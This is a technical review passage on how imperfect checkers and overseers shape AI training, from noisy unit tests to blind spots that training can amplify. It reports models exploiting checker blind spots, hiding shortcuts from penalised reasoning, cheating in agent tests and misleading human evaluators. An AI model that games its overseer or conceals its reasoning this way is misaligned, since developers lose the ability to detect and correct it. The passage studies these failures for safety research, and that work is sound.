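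To test it, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 Python problems. They checked each program with unit tests, then flipped some of the pass/fail results at random. They ran each setting five times, with two passes through the problems per run, and evaluated the model on 594 other problems with no noise. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of those 594 problems on the first attempt.

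| Miss rate | False-alarm rate | J | Solved at first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The change at J = 0 is clear. None of the noisy runs had caught up when training ended, so the experiment doesn't show that they would have, and Rad and colleagues leave the question open.

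At a J of 0.3, misses did more harm than false alarms. This fits the equation: at the model's initial success rate, J/σ is about 1.6 with only false alarms and 0.7 with only misses. Most outputs were bad at the start, so when the checker passed 70% of the bad ones, they outnumbered the good ones among the outputs that passed.

Late in training the order reverses, because once nearly all outputs are good, most failing verdicts are false alarms, which obscure the few correct ones. According to the theory, the share of bad outputs, p, then falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the training time, rather than 1/t² as it would without false alarms. Reducing p from 1% to one in a million takes about 10,000 times as much training as reaching 1% did, compared with about 100 times without false alarms.

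The difference matters even more for a mistake bound. Suppose the system produces outputs at a steady rate while it learns. The expected number of bad outputs stays bounded if p falls like 1/t², but grows without limit, like log t, if p falls like 1/t. Random false alarms can therefore remove the bound on expected mistakes even though the share of bad outputs still goes to zero.

### Can more computation make up for the noise?

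Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, a workshop paper at ICML, a machine-learning conference. They trained two smaller Qwen models on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, with miss and false-alarm rates from 0% to 50%. They ran each combination of rates with 8, 16 and 32 attempts per problem. More attempts helped at every noise level, but the gap between clean and noisy training remained. In a curve fitted to the results for the larger of the two models, each doubling of the attempts raises accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while miss and false-alarm rates of 40% lower it by about 18 points.

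In an appendix by Mitsuhashi and colleagues, the larger model did better with 64 attempts per problem and 30% of verdicts flipped than with four attempts and no noise. This supports a milder conclusion than their claim that computation can't replace a good checker. They also report that false alarms steadily reduce accuracy, but in their fitted curve, accuracy rises by about eight points as false alarms go from zero to 27%, if there are no misses. With only one run per setting, neither that finding nor the curve is very reliable.

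The study also contradicts the theory less directly than it seems to. Rad and colleagues predicted that noisy training would catch up given more time, but Mitsuhashi and colleagues added attempts per problem instead of training for longer. Mitsuhashi and colleagues kept to one pass through the data because the training reward had levelled off well before the end. This could be due to the *KL penalty*, a common addition to the reward that discourages the model from moving far from its starting point. Mitsuhashi and colleagues used one, while Rad and colleagues switched it off in their experiment. Under Rad and colleagues' theory, when the penalty is on, p no longer goes to zero but settles at a level that depends on J, and further training doesn't lower it.

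Gupta and Joshi (2026) use the same argument in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, to explain losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points that El Mansouri and colleagues found under random noise. They conclude that random errors mostly slow learning, but also lower the final accuracy if there is a KL penalty or a fixed training budget. However, J alone doesn't determine how a model responds to noise. In experiments by Lv and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards flipped on 40% of the questions, against 76% with none flipped. Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size, collapsed with 30% flipped, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts only a delay.

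How the errors are grouped also matters. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B to write short Python programs. In their main experiment, each error inverted the test results for all the attempts at a problem. With errors on 30% of the problems, the model stayed within about two points of clean training, although the uncertainty is large enough to hide bigger losses. Inverting a whole group reverses every score in it, so at a 30% error rate the average training signal still points in the right direction, at 40% of its clean strength. When errors affected individual attempts instead, a rate of only 10% lowered the model's best score from 0.900 to 0.864. Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time a problem came up, and they note that their experiments don't model persistent blind spots.

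If the developers know the error rates, they can correct for them. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces each reward with (reward − miss rate)/J, where J is 1 minus the sum of the miss and false-alarm rates. With a miss rate of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, a pass becomes about 1.29 and a fail about −0.14. Bad outputs then average exactly 0 and good ones exactly 1. As J approaches zero, the corrected rewards become very large and erratic, so Cai and colleagues also offer a version that needs only the false-alarm rate, which they estimate by sending a sample of the rejected answers to a second checker. Both versions assume that the chance of an error doesn't depend on the particular answer.

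A rise in accuracy is not good evidence that a checker is informative. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B random rewards, for which J is 0, and its score on a mathematics test rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. According to Gupta and Joshi, the gains did not carry over to other model families and largely vanished on a newer test. Researchers disagree about the cause. The model may have already seen many of the test questions, or the training method may amplify habits it already had.

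### Why the average can recover while catastrophes remain

All these experiments measure changes of a percentage point or more. Even a model that solved all 594 of Rad and colleagues' test problems could have a failure rate of 0.5%, at 95% confidence. Angluin and Laird's theorem can guarantee a failure rate of one in a million, but only on average over the distribution the cases are drawn from, so the remaining failures could all occur in one situation, such as on a single street.

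The equation for p has a similar weakness. p falls more slowly as it gets smaller, because the model rarely produces the bad output that training is supposed to penalise. Christiano's loop relies on an adversary to find such rare failures, so its guarantee concerns the worst inputs anyone can find. Noise can make the model's behaviour on those inputs worse while its average behaviour stays good.

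Large neural networks can fit every label in their training data, including the wrong ones, and still do well on new cases. *How Benign Is Benign Overfitting?* (Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues, 2020) showed that fitting the wrong labels leaves them open to attack. A network that has memorised a wrong label gives the wrong answer at that point. Random test cases seldom land exactly there, so average accuracy barely drops. But an adversary that can alter inputs slightly can move a nearby input to that point.

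More data makes the problem worse because it puts more mislabelled examples within an adversary's reach. Suppose 1% of labels are wrong at random, and the adversary can move an input anywhere within a neighbourhood that contains 500 training examples. The chance that all 500 labels are right is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%, so the adversary can reach a mislabelled example in more than 99% of such neighbourhoods. Angluin and Laird's learner avoids this because it chooses from a fixed list of rules and allows the best one to disagree with some labels.

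In *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise*, Paleka and Sanyal (2022) proved a version of the result for any data distribution. They found that uniformly random label errors create almost as much vulnerability as the same share of errors placed by an opponent. They also gave evidence that label errors in real data sets usually do less harm than uniformly random ones, because real errors are less evenly spread.

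Because the hardening loop runs until nothing is flagged, it pushes the learner towards fitting every label. If the analyst passes one drive in which the car sped past a school, and the faster drive earned more reward, the network may learn to speed in a small range of similar situations. An adversary could find those situations, and the analyst would probably flag the speeding on a fresh reading, so the loop can repair the damage as long as the errors are random. Rereading each transcript before it enters the training data would prevent most of these failures, since a second reading would probably catch a random error. But an analyst who follows the 6.5-metre guideline would give the same wrong answer on all 55 readings.

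## Why does a low average error rate not bound the risk after training?

Suppose the developers want to know how often the analyst with the 6.5-metre guideline makes mistakes. They collect drives from before training and have a panel of experts with plenty of time judge each one. The panel finds that one drive in 10,000 is a catastrophe that the analyst passed. This figure describes only the drives from before training. Training then makes some drives more common and others rarer, partly based on the analyst's verdicts. Error rates can change a great deal with the source of the cases. In one example from Gupta and Joshi, the share of wrong answers that a checker recognised fell from 68% to 17% as the model producing them got stronger.

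### How much can training raise the risk?

Let m be the miss rate before training, which here means the share of all transcripts that are missed catastrophes. Let K be the largest factor by which training has raised the probability of any one transcript. Each missed catastrophe is now at most K times as likely as it was, so adding up their probabilities gives

risk of a missed catastrophe after training ≤ K × m.

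If the hardening loop has removed everything the analyst flags, the only catastrophes left are those the analyst missed, so the bound covers the whole risk. The bound holds regardless of how the learner works or what causes the analyst's errors.

Selection pressure is easiest to measure in bits. A factor of K is log2 K bits, so each extra bit doubles the bound on the risk. With a miss rate of 1 in 10,000, the risk can be as high as 10% after 10 bits and 82% after 13. At 13.3 bits the bound reaches 100%, so it no longer limits the risk.

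Even a simple selection method can reach thirteen bits. In *best-of-n* selection, a program draws n candidates from an untrained model and keeps the one the overseer scores highest. A transcript can be selected only if it is among the n candidates, so K is at most n, and with 10,000 candidates the bound no longer rules anything out. The chance that at least one of them is a missed catastrophe is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%. If the analyst gives the highest scores to fast drives that seem legal, this is also the chance that a missed catastrophe is selected.

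Reinforcement learning can apply far more pressure than this. The probability of a drive is the product of the probabilities of its decisions. If training doubles the probability of 14 of those decisions, the whole drive becomes 16,384 times as likely.

A car can be safe even when the bound is empty, because a car that always made the same safe drive would also have an enormous K. Whether the car is dangerous depends on whether the transcripts that training favoured include the missed catastrophes.

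K can also be misleadingly large because it depends on a single transcript. An alternative is C, the average factor by which training raised the probability of the transcripts that the trained learner produces. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the risk is at most √(C × m). If K is a million but C is only 100, the bound using K is useless, but the bound using C limits the risk to 10%. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) uses an inequality of this kind to analyse how language models choose among candidate answers.

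The KL penalty limits a different average, the mean number of bits by which training raised the probability of the model's outputs. This average can stay small while one transcript becomes much more likely. Suppose training raises the probability of a particular catastrophic transcript from one in a billion to one in a thousand. That is a rise of about 20 bits, but it adds only about 0.02 bits to the average.

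Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that a KL penalty can fail completely if the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous overestimates are not vanishingly rare. Some policies then earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original model. If the errors are light-tailed, loosening the penalty makes the best policies arbitrarily useful. The reward models they measured looked light-tailed, but they warn that future ones may not be. The theorem concerns rewards with no upper limit, so it doesn't apply directly to an overseer who only passes or flags.

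### Three kinds of behaviour

The results on random noise do not resolve this problem because they do not cover a checker with a blind spot, which passes some kinds of bad output more often than others. Rad and colleagues showed that training moves in the right direction whenever J, which is 1 minus the sum of the miss and false-alarm rates, is above zero, but they derived this for a checker that passes every kind of bad output equally often.

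Suppose the untrained car does three kinds of things:

- On 90% of drives it drives safely. The analyst wrongly flags 10% of these drives.
- On 9.99% it speeds past a school, and the analyst always flags it.
- On 0.01% it speeds on a 6.8-metre residential street, and the analyst always passes it.

This analyst catches 99.9% of catastrophes and passes 90% of safe drives, so J is 0.899. In each round of training, the developers keep the drives the analyst passes and train the car to reproduce their mix of behaviours. This multiplies each behaviour's share by its pass rate and rescales the shares to add up to 100%.

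| Rounds of training | Safe | Speeding past a school | Speeding on a 6.8-metre street | Drives the analyst passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9.99% | 0.01% | 81.0% |
| 1 | 99.99% | 0% | 0.012% | 90.0% |
| 50 | 97.9% | 0% | 2.1% | 90.2% |
| 87 | 48.5% | 0% | 51.5% | 95.2% |
| 100 | 19.3% | 0% | 80.7% | 98.1% |

The first round works very well, but it leaves only the catastrophes that the analyst can't recognise. These always pass, while the analyst still flags one safe drive in ten, so J drops from 0.899 to −0.1 even though the analyst hasn't changed. From then on, speeding on 6.8-metre streets gains about 11% relative to safe driving in every round, while the analyst's records show steady improvement.

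A lower false-alarm rate only delays this. If the analyst flags 1% of safe drives instead of 10%, missed catastrophes become more common than safe driving after about 900 rounds instead of 87. With no false alarms, the two behaviours are equally likely to pass, so the share of missed catastrophes stays at about 0.011% however long training continues.

How quickly a rare blind spot grows depends on the training method. Under the rule in this example, a blind spot that starts a hundred times rarer needs only about 44 more rounds to take over. In Rad and colleagues' model of GRPO, the change in a behaviour's weight also depends on how common the behaviour already is. Once the school speeding is gone, their equation with J at −0.1 makes the share of missed catastrophes grow at a rate proportional to its square, so a blind spot a hundred times rarer takes about a hundred times as long to take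 over. While some school speeding remains, safe driving can even increase relative to the blind spot because it is more common. Plain GRPO might therefore never reach a very rare blind spot in practice, although in the idealised theory it eventually does.

### Low error and high regret

Fluri, Lang and colleagues studied this problem for reward models in general in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024). They call it an error-regret mismatch, in which the reward model has a low average error on its data, but the policy that earns the most reward from it has high regret under the true reward. They proved that a low enough error guarantees low regret if the data cover every situation and action. But for any fixed error above zero, some data distributions allow a mismatch. This happens when a bad policy keeps to situations and actions that together make up less of the data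 than the permitted error. The reward model can then be completely wrong about everything that policy does and still stay within the permitted error.

Suppose streets between 6.5 and 7 metres wide make up 0.005% of the data. A reward model that approves of speeding on all of them, and is right everywhere else, has an average error below 1 in 10,000. A policy that drives only on such streets and always speeds there would get a perfect score from the reward model. To rule this out by average error alone, developers would need an error well below 0.005%. If a dangerous situation made up only a billionth of the data, they would need an error below a billionth. Fluri and colleagues also showed that similar problems persist when training penalises departures from the original policy.

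Huang and colleagues worked out how the loss grows in best-of-n selection. They measure the reward model's mean squared error, ε², on answers from the original model. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, and we leave out constants and logarithms, the regret is at most

C/n + √(n × ε²),

where C now describes the good policy that the method is trying to match, and measures how far that policy departs from the original model. The first term shrinks as n grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer. The second grows, because a larger sample is also more likely to contain a badly overrated one. With C at 10 and ε² at 1 in 10,000, the two terms are equal at 100 candidates.

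A simple example illustrates the square root. Suppose the reward model overrates 1% of answers by 0.1 and rates the rest correctly. Its mean squared error is 0.0001, and its average error is 0.001. But a sample of 100 answers has a 63% chance of containing an overrated one. If an overrated answer is selected whenever the sample contains one, the loss is 0.1 each time, and the expected loss is about 0.06.

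Huang and colleagues proved that this growth occurs on some tasks, so a better analysis of best-of-n could not remove it. They also proved a lower bound on regret for every method that samples answers and looks at their scores. For any such method and any C of at least 16 that the original model allows, there is a task on which its regret is at least a quarter of √(C × ε²). With C at 100 and ε² at 1 in 10,000, that is 0.025. A method that limits selection pressure can get within a constant factor of this bound, but no such method can guarantee less than the bound, however much computation it uses. All these results are about average reward. A regret of 0.025 may be acceptable for a chatbot, but it would be far too high if it meant one catastrophe in 40 drives.

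### What an overseer's scores reveal

An overseer who scores transcripts becomes stricter when the threshold for passing is raised. Let F be the share of catastrophic drives that pass at a given threshold, and T the share of safe drives that pass. The *ROC curve* plots T against F for every threshold. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, proved that this curve and the original model's accuracy completely determine how well best-of-n and *rejection sampling* do on a given question. Rejection sampling draws answers until one passes the threshold.

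For rejection sampling the formula is simple. If a share π of the original drives are safe, the share of safe drives among those that pass is

Tπ / (Tπ + F(1 − π)).

Selection multiplies the odds that a drive is safe by T/F. A stricter threshold lowers both T and F, so it takes more draws to find a drive that passes.

As computation increases, both methods approach the same accuracy, which depends on the slope of the ROC curve at its start, where almost nothing passes. The final odds of a correct answer are the original odds times this slope. If the car drives safely 90% of the time, its odds are 9 to 1. To cut catastrophes to one in a million drives, the slope would have to be about 111,000, meaning that at the strictest thresholds a safe drive would be about 111,000 times as likely to pass as a catastrophic one. The formula assumes that each answer is either right or wrong and that the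 curve is smooth near its start. If some threshold passes some of the safe drives and no catastrophes, the final accuracy is 100%.

The area under the whole ROC curve, a common measure of an overseer's quality, is the chance that a random safe drive scores higher than a random catastrophic one. This area can be almost perfect while the curve's slope at the start is zero. Suppose the analyst in the three-behaviour example gives scores instead of verdicts. Speeding on 6.8-metre streets scores highest because it is fast and seems legal, safe driving comes next, and speeding past schools comes last. The area is 99.9%, since only one catastrophe in a thousand outranks a safe drive. But the highest-scoring drives are all catastrophic, so the final accuracy of best-of-n is zero.

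A small test would not reveal this, because the selected drive is safe 90% of the time with one candidate, 99.9% with ten, and 99% with 100. That rate falls to 90% with 1,000 candidates and 37% with 10,000, and with 100,000 the method almost always selects a catastrophe.

Dorner and colleagues proved that results at smaller budgets generally can't rule out this kind of surprise. For any record of rejection sampling's accuracy up to some budget, one overseer consistent with the record leads to 0% accuracy at the largest budgets and another leads to 100%, unless the record already covers the strictest threshold or shows an accuracy of zero. The result for best-of-n is almost the same. If the final accuracy is below 100%, other overseers can match the early results as closely as one likes and still end at either extreme. This is possible because small budgets test how the overseer treats ordinary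 answers, while accuracy at large budgets depends on the few answers with the highest scores.

The developers can rule out a decline if they know that a drive with a higher score is always at least as likely to be safe. A blind spot that gets the highest scores violates this condition. When the condition holds, the ROC curve is concave and more selection never makes either method worse, but the developers still cannot tell from early results whether accuracy will stop improving or rise to 100%.

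In experiments with Qwen and Llama models, Dorner and colleagues collected 1,000 answers to each of several arithmetic questions and closely predicted the accuracy of both methods from the estimated ROC curves. On one question, best-of-n gave nearly the same results with different verifiers for up to three candidates, but the results diverged with more candidates. Across the whole arithmetic test, a small and a large verifier also did equally well at low budgets, but a gap opened at higher ones.

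Dorner and colleagues suggest that the limit from the ROC curve may also apply to trained models. As the KL penalty shrinks to zero, the optimal policy for a pass-or-fail reward approaches the output of rejection sampling with the same overseer. However, real training doesn't necessarily find the optimal policy.

An overseer who only passes or flags answers can be safer than one who scores them. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, compares picking at random among the answers that pass with picking the answer with the highest score. Random picking can do no worse than the average quality of the passed answers, if at least one passes. In the three-behaviour example, about one passed drive in 8,100 is a catastrophe, whether the program draws ten candidates or ten million. When the highest score is picked, the result depends only on the quality of the highest-scoring answers. The pass-or-flag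 overseer loses the advantage if something else ranks the passed drives. For example, if the developers take the fastest drive that the analyst passes, speed acts as the score.

Iyengar also shows why small budgets look so good. With n candidates, the possibility of a wrong answer passing lowers the chance of submitting a correct one by at most n times the average rate at which wrong answers pass. If that rate is 1 in 10,000, the chance drops by at most 0.1 percentage points with ten candidates.

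Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found that wrong programs that pass their tests limit what repeated attempts can achieve. When they accounted for the harm of submitting a wrong program, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even ignoring the cost of computation. This is because problems that need many attempts tend to be hard, and a program that passes the tests for a hard problem is more likely to be wrong. When the harm from a wrong program outweighed the benefit of a correct one, the best number of attempts for a weak model could be zero.

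### Does the learner have to find the blind spot?

None of these results shows that training must lead to a catastrophe. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research non-profit FAR.AI, argues that the risk depends on both the learner's ability and its incentive to exploit its overseer. The "adversary" may be just gradient descent, the standard training procedure, which the essay calls relatively stupid. A blind spot might do no harm because it is rare, hard to reach, or no more rewarding than safe behaviour.

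A low miss rate m is enough only if K × m stays below the risk that the developers will accept. For a risk of one in a million and a K of 1,000, the miss rate has to be one in a billion or less. To establish this by random sampling with 95% confidence, the panel of experts would have to check about three billion drives and find no misses. The developers would also need a reason to believe that K is at most 1,000, and ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't provide one. A search can still find failures that are rare in normal use. The FAR.AI essay cites an attack on KataGo, a superhuman Go program, in which an opponent trained with less than 14% as much computation as KataGo beat it in 97% of games.

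A blind spot that is hard to reach is safe if the learner never produces the behaviour during training and doesn't pick it up from anything similar. Rad and colleagues' equations support this in the extreme case, where a behaviour with a starting probability of exactly zero stays at zero. But language models give almost every output some probability, however small, so safety then depends on whether partial progress earns reward.

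Suppose a catastrophe requires 20 particular decisions, and the learner makes each with 10% probability. If only the complete sequence earns extra reward, the learner will in practice never find it, because it occurs about once in 10^20 attempts. If each decision earns a little reward by itself, training can raise each probability to 90%, and the whole sequence then occurs 12% of the time. The car's blind spot is similarly easy to reach, because a car that has learned to drive fast on seven-metre streets needs to change very little to speed on 6.9-metre ones. A learner that can work out what its overseer will approve doesn't need trial and error to find the blind spot.

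A theorem supports the argument that blind spots earn no extra reward. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) restates a known result for an overseer who raises no false alarms. The optimal policy under a KL penalty keeps the original odds between any two answers with the same reward. So on any given question, training increases the share of answers the overseer passes but doesn't change the proportions among them.

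Even under these conditions, the absolute risk can rise sharply. Suppose that on a hard task the overseer passes one attempt in 1,000, and a tenth of those are catastrophes it missed. Missed catastrophes then rise from one attempt in 10,000 before training to one in ten once training has filtered out everything the overseer flags.

The theorem also assumes that training reaches the exact optimum. Real training takes small steps, and a network uses the same parameters for every question, so what it learns on one question affects its answers to others. Li and colleagues tested this effect on 64 multiplication problems, with a checker that accepted one wrong answer to each. When the checker accepted a different wrong answer on each problem, training cut the share of accepted answers that were wrong from about 13% to 2.5%, because training on the other 63 problems penalised each wrong answer.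 When it accepted the same wrong answer on every problem, the share ended at about 16% on average, although five of the ten runs finished below the original 13%. With steps three times as large, the share rose by 60 percentage points. An isolated error by the checker is therefore less worrying than one it repeats on every problem.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derived an exact condition for when this happens under continuous gradient training, again with a fixed overseer and no false alarms. Let g, h and r be the directions in parameter space that most increase the log-probability of correct, missed and rejected answers. If q is the share of misses among the passed answers, then q grows whenever

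(h − g)·(g − r) + q|h − g|² > 0.

The first term is positive if the changes that make correct answers more likely than rejected ones also make misses more likely than correct ones. This could happen if confident answers pass more often than hesitant ones and the missed errors are the most confident of all. The second term is never negative, and for given directions it grows with q, so the more common misses are, the more this term adds to them. A blind spot that earns no extra reward stays harmless only if the first term is negative enough to cancel the second.

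The developers cannot tell from the overseer's verdicts whether this condition holds, because they don't know which of the passed answers are misses. Moya and colleagues proved that the complete training record, including every gradient, has exactly the same distribution whether or not any passed answers are wrong. They also proved that no correction based on this record alone is guaranteed to reduce the misses without also reducing the correct answers. The developers need labels from a source that doesn't share the overseer's blind spot.

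## Do trained models find their overseers' blind spots?

Researchers can get independent labels by picking a task with known answers and giving the learner a worse overseer than the one available to the researchers. They can then count the misses, which the car's developers cannot do.

### Planted errors in arithmetic

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) did this with sums of three to six decimal numbers. They trained two language models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, for up to 500 steps, with four attempts at each of 64 new sums per step. With an accurate checker, both models went from about 20% right to about 90%. In other runs, they trained the models with a checker that had a planted error and used the accurate one only to measure how many sums the models got right.

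Systematic false alarms only delayed learning. When the checker rejected correct answers in a common mathematical format, the models dropped the format and caught up. A more extreme checker rejected every answer that its language detector flagged as English, which at first included nearly all the correct ones. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, OLMo learned to write English that the detector missed, and both models' accuracy recovered. But if the checker rejects everything in some domain, the model can't learn anything there, a case that resembles the car in the fog.

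Checkers that systematically missed wrong answers did lasting damage. One checker accepted answers that were merely close to the right one, and by about step 50 it was passing nearly every wrong answer the models gave. Since almost every attempt then earned the same reward, the models had no differences in reward to learn from, and accuracy levelled off below the clean result. Another checker accepted any answer that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", accuracy levelled off in the same way, but when it was "python", accuracy fell to almost zero. The models had learned to follow "Certainly" with ordinary working, but to accompany "python" with imitation program code and a made-up result.

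Gupta and Joshi note that a model can learn to trigger or avoid a systematic error but not a random one. A model can avoid whatever triggers a false alarm, and the remaining feedback is then accurate, but it earns reward by repeating whatever the overseer misses. The kind of error an overseer makes can therefore matter more than the number. On 500 mathematics problems, Cai and colleagues counted 52 false alarms and no misses from a rule-based checker, but 81 false alarms and 168 misses from a language-model judge.

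Egashira and colleagues measured a trigger's *conditional advantage* to explain why some misses were worse than others. They used the accurate checker to score each output containing the trigger against the other attempts at the same sum, as in GRPO, and averaged the scores. If one of four attempts is right, it scores about 1.73 and the others score about −0.58 each. In experiments with many three-token phrases as triggers, the outcome depended mainly on this average and on how common the phrase was before training.

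| Trigger before training | Goes with better answers | Goes with worse answers |
|---|---|---|
| Common | Accuracy levels off | Accuracy collapses |
| Rare | Trigger spreads, accuracy levels off | Trigger fades, little effect |

The checker's overall error rate was a poor guide to how well the models turned out. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of near-misses the checker accepted, keeping only those on one side of the right answer. The new checker made fewer errors at the start of training, but the models ended up worse, especially OLMo, probably because the reward now pushed them to estimate consistently too high or too low.

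A catastrophe in a blind spot is most like a rare trigger that goes with worse answers, so it is encouraging that those triggers faded. Their fading also fits the equations of Rad and colleagues, in which common good behaviour can crowd out a rare blind spot. But a 500-step run contains only 128,000 attempts, so a failure that comes up once in ten million would probably never have appeared. The experiment can't show what would happen to such a failure under more training or a deliberate search.

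Egashira and colleagues also tried using the accurate checker on some training steps. Using it on one step in ten was mostly enough to repair the runs that had levelled off, but preventing a collapse required it on every second step. In most cases the models kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning, so the faulty checker passed everything and only the accurate one still provided a useful training signal. Occasional expert review can therefore restore average performance without removing the behaviour that the regular overseer wrongly rewards.

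### Gaps that nobody planted

Program tests often have blind spots. *MBPP*, a widely used set of short Python exercises, has about three tests per exercise, and a wrong program that passes them once will pass them every time. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 of these exercises, using the original tests to determine the reward in five runs and a newer set with about 105 tests per exercise in another five. Each run lasted 400 steps, and Zhang chose the main analyses before seeing the results.

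The weak tests did little measurable harm. On 292 other exercises, scored with the newer tests, the models trained on the weak tests were 0.20 percentage points behind, with a 95% upper bound of 0.75 points. The models didn't drift towards the blind spots during training either. Of the rewarded programs, 14.5% failed the newer tests in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last quarter, a difference that could easily be chance.

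In two other model families, the share of such programs was flat or fell slightly. Zhang then ran both families for 800 steps and again found no growth, although the test probably would not have detected a four-point rise in one of them.

Some of these apparent misses were caused by the newer tests. Zhang examined all 2,821 apparent misses from the first model and classed 47.6% as programs that were really wrong. The apparent misses were also easy to locate before training. Zhang drew 16 programs per exercise from the untrained model and noted the exercises where some programs passed the weak tests but failed the newer ones. On those exercises, 45.9% of the programs rewarded during training were apparent misses, compared with 2.1% on the rest.

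The lack of growth is expected when correct and wrong programs that pass earn the same reward. Wrong programs earn all the reward only when every passing attempt at an exercise is wrong, which happened in 12% to 14% of the groups with at least one passing attempt, depending on the model family.

In both studies, the outcome depended heavily on what the model was already doing before training, and much of what happened didn't show in the overall error rate. The studies differ on whether missed errors increase. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, the same trick worked on every sum and was easier to learn than arithmetic, whereas a wrong program that passes the tests for one exercise usually doesn't help with the next. Li and colleagues found the same contrast in their multiplication experiment. The analyst's 6.5-metre guideline is more like the planted errors because it applies on every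 street.

Zhang's result measures average performance in models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and a harm of one in 10,000 would be far too rare for it to detect. An exploratory follow-up also suggests that stronger learners make errors that are harder to recognise. Zhang tested whether two much larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiMo-v2.5-Pro, could tell programs with missed errors from correct ones. On the small model's programs, they ranked the correct program higher 89% and 79% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On their own programs, they did so 62% and 64% of the time. Having each model judge the other's programs didn't clearly help, so the difficulty may have more to do with the programs than with judging one's own work.

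### When a penalty removes the visible failures

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a different kind of blind spot, in a small training run at Google that was not part of any production model. A penalty for shortcuts (earning the reward without doing the task as intended) accidentally reached the model's written reasoning.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's safety report. Over the run, mentions of shortcuts in the model's reasoning fell by 61%, but features of its solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the training signal, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall.

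If shortcuts really became 26% more common, the number the model did not mention roughly quadrupled, while the number it mentioned fell by only about a tenth. An overseer who tracked only the wording would have recorded a large improvement.

Christiano warned in 2018 that repeated selection may remove the failures we can understand and leave those we can't. Google's run is a mild example, because the researchers could still recognise silent shortcuts by examining the solutions. If they had been unable to recognise them there too, their only evidence would have been the 61% fall. OpenAI had already tested such penalties deliberately, and its model learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating, according to The Decoder's *Suppressing AI's bad thoughts just teaches it to scheme in private*. Google cites its run as an example of why it doesn't penalise a model's written reasoning.

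The warning also applies to the low cheating rates of current models. The security company Gray Swan tested AI agents in 25 scenarios where they could cheat. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, and above 10% for models from several other companies. Such a benchmark can count only the cheating its graders recognise. Even at 0.8%, an agent with 100 independent opportunities would cheat at least once about 55% of the time.

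### Earlier results with reward models and people

The best-known measurements of an exploited overseer come from an older paper, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large reward model, which they called the gold model, in place of human judgment so that they could consult it as often as they liked. They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's labels, then optimised a language model against one of them. The smaller reward model's score kept rising, while the gold model's score typically rose and then fell.

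Gao and colleagues described the gold score, relative to its starting value, with two formulas:

best-of-n selection: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which is the average that a KL penalty limits, measured with natural logarithms. Of the two fitted constants, α mostly determines the early gains, and β mostly determines how quickly errors in the reward model reduce them.

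For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the peak comes at about 150 candidates, and the gain is gone by about 24 million. Larger reward models generally reached higher peaks. In the reinforcement learning runs, a KL penalty didn't improve the gold score at a given distance, though Gao and colleagues cautioned that this might depend on their settings.

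These curves show an average score assigned by another model, not how often anything catastrophic happens. Later researchers have tried to delay the decline with ensembles of reward models, and Kwa and colleagues worked out when a KL penalty can't prevent it. Egashira and colleagues found in experiments that with a pass-or-fail checker, there may be no decline or a complete one, depending on which errors the checker makes.

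In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used human feedback to train models on questions about long passages and on programming problems, then gave human overseers three to ten minutes to judge each answer. Training made the answers more convincing but no more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading questions and 18.3 on the programming problems.

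A miss rate can rise just because training removes the errors that people recognise, as in the three-behaviour example. But in this study accuracy didn't improve, so there were about as many wrong answers as before, and people accepted more of them. The evaluators were short of time, and more careful ones might have done better.

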